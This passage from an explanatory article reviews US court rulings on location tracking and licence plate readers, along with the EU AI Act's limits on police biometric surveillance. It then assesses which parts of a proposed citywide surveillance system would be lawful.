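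The shorter storage period is a real concession because it limits how far back anyone can trace a driver. It is also shorter than many people asked for. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 53 percent wanted police to delete data unconnected to a crime within 30 days or sooner, and another 21 percent didn't want them to collect it at all. Shorter storage can't satisfy that last group or people like O'Rourke, who told NPR, "I don't want to pay to be surveilled."

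### American rulings on long-term tracking

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause. Watching somebody in the street traditionally did not count as a search, because anyone could do it. Courts now have to decide whether that still holds when a machine records everybody and stores the data.

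In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered cell tower records showing roughly where a suspect's phone had been over 127 days. It ruled that getting such records is a search, because they reveal a person's whole pattern of movement and let police trace the past movements of people nobody suspected at the time. The Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

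*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* concerned a program closer to Ellison's idea. In 2020, planes over Baltimore photographed about 90 percent of the city every second during daylight. People appeared only as dots, but police could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house and identify the person with other cameras. The city kept the images for 45 days. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the city. In June 2021 the full court reversed that ruling by eight votes to seven, holding that the program let police reconstruct everyone's movements and that using it without a warrant was unconstitutional.

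The most important recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June by six votes to three. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had Google identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. Google's records showed a phone's location to within 20 meters about every two minutes. The government argued that obtaining such a short stretch of data, two hours at most, should not count as a search. The Court disagreed because even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political office. Police had obtained a warrant, and the justices left the appeals court to decide whether it was valid.

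Google had meanwhile moved these records onto users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests, of which it received more than 11,000 in 2020. A company's decision about where to store data can restrict the police before a court ruling does.

### Judges disagree about plate readers

*Chatrie* did not settle the law on license plate readers, as the following cases show.

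| Case | Location records per day | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 101 | 127 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | 720 | Up to 2 hours | Yes |
| Norfolk, Virginia, January 2026 | about 3.5 | 4½ months | No |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | about 2 | 1 month | Yes |

In the Norfolk case, the city's Flock cameras had photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times, according to WHRO (2026). The judge held that these photographs did not capture the whole of his movements. When asked whether such a network could ever become unconstitutional, he answered that in Norfolk, at least, it was "not today." Schmidt has appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which will have to consider both *Chatrie* and its own Baltimore decision.

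In Oklahoma, a deputy looked up Melisa Kyle's car for no apparent reason except its California plates and received a month of data showing more than 50 sightings in several states. On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence in Kyle's drug trafficking case. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and described the searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice".

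Alabama judge Bill Lewis rejected her reasoning in November. He relied on an older rule that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, quotes his view that the database provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location" and that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system will become.

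Kyle's car had produced fewer sightings per day than Schmidt's, so the judges did not rely on the number of photographs alone. Lewis has a point that a phone reveals far more than a car, since it goes indoors with its owner. Hill's reading fits *Chatrie* better on quantity, because the Supreme Court refused to use the amount of data to decide whether a search had taken place. Most rulings so far favor the police. Flock Safety's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026) counts more than 30 courts that agree, though all of them ruled before *Chatrie*. At least one federal court has agreed with them since then, in September. None of these trial court decisions binds judges elsewhere.

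The decisions in favor of plate readers give Ellison little support because they depend on the gaps between cameras. A city that was "constantly recording and reporting everything" would have no such gaps, so its lawyers could not argue that the cameras captured only a snapshot.

### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in publicly accessible places. The ban has three exceptions: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even in these cases, the country must have passed its own law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must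 request it within 24 hours.

Several other bans took effect on the same date. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or surveillance footage. Police may not use software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

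The Act allows searches of recorded video for a face but classes them as high-risk, and will require approval for each search and a link to a particular crime. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, police who search recordings must follow data protection law and their own country's rules.

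### What the law would let Ellison build

Most of the legal obstacles apply to surveillance of citizens rather than police officers. No court has ruled on Ellison's system as a whole, so some of these entries are predictions.

| Part of the system | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Body cameras that officers can't turn off | Mostly allowed, though state law may forbid recording in places such as bathrooms | Possible, within data protection and employment law |
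| Software that tells the chief when an officer is violent | Allowed | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| School cameras that recognize strangers by face | No national ban, but New York State forbids it | Not covered by the police ban, but data protection law sets strict limits |
| A drone that follows a fleeing car | Allowed for a short chase | Allowed if it does not identify faces live |
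| Software that reports a fight without identifying anyone | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Identifying and following everyone in public | Probably a search that needs a warrant | Banned for police if done live by face |

A warrant has to describe what police will search and why, so no judge could issue one for an entire population. Under a warrant rule, a city might still record everything and ask a judge for permission to search the recordings after a crime. That would help detectives, but the rule would prevent the live reports about named citizens that were supposed to keep them on their best behavior.
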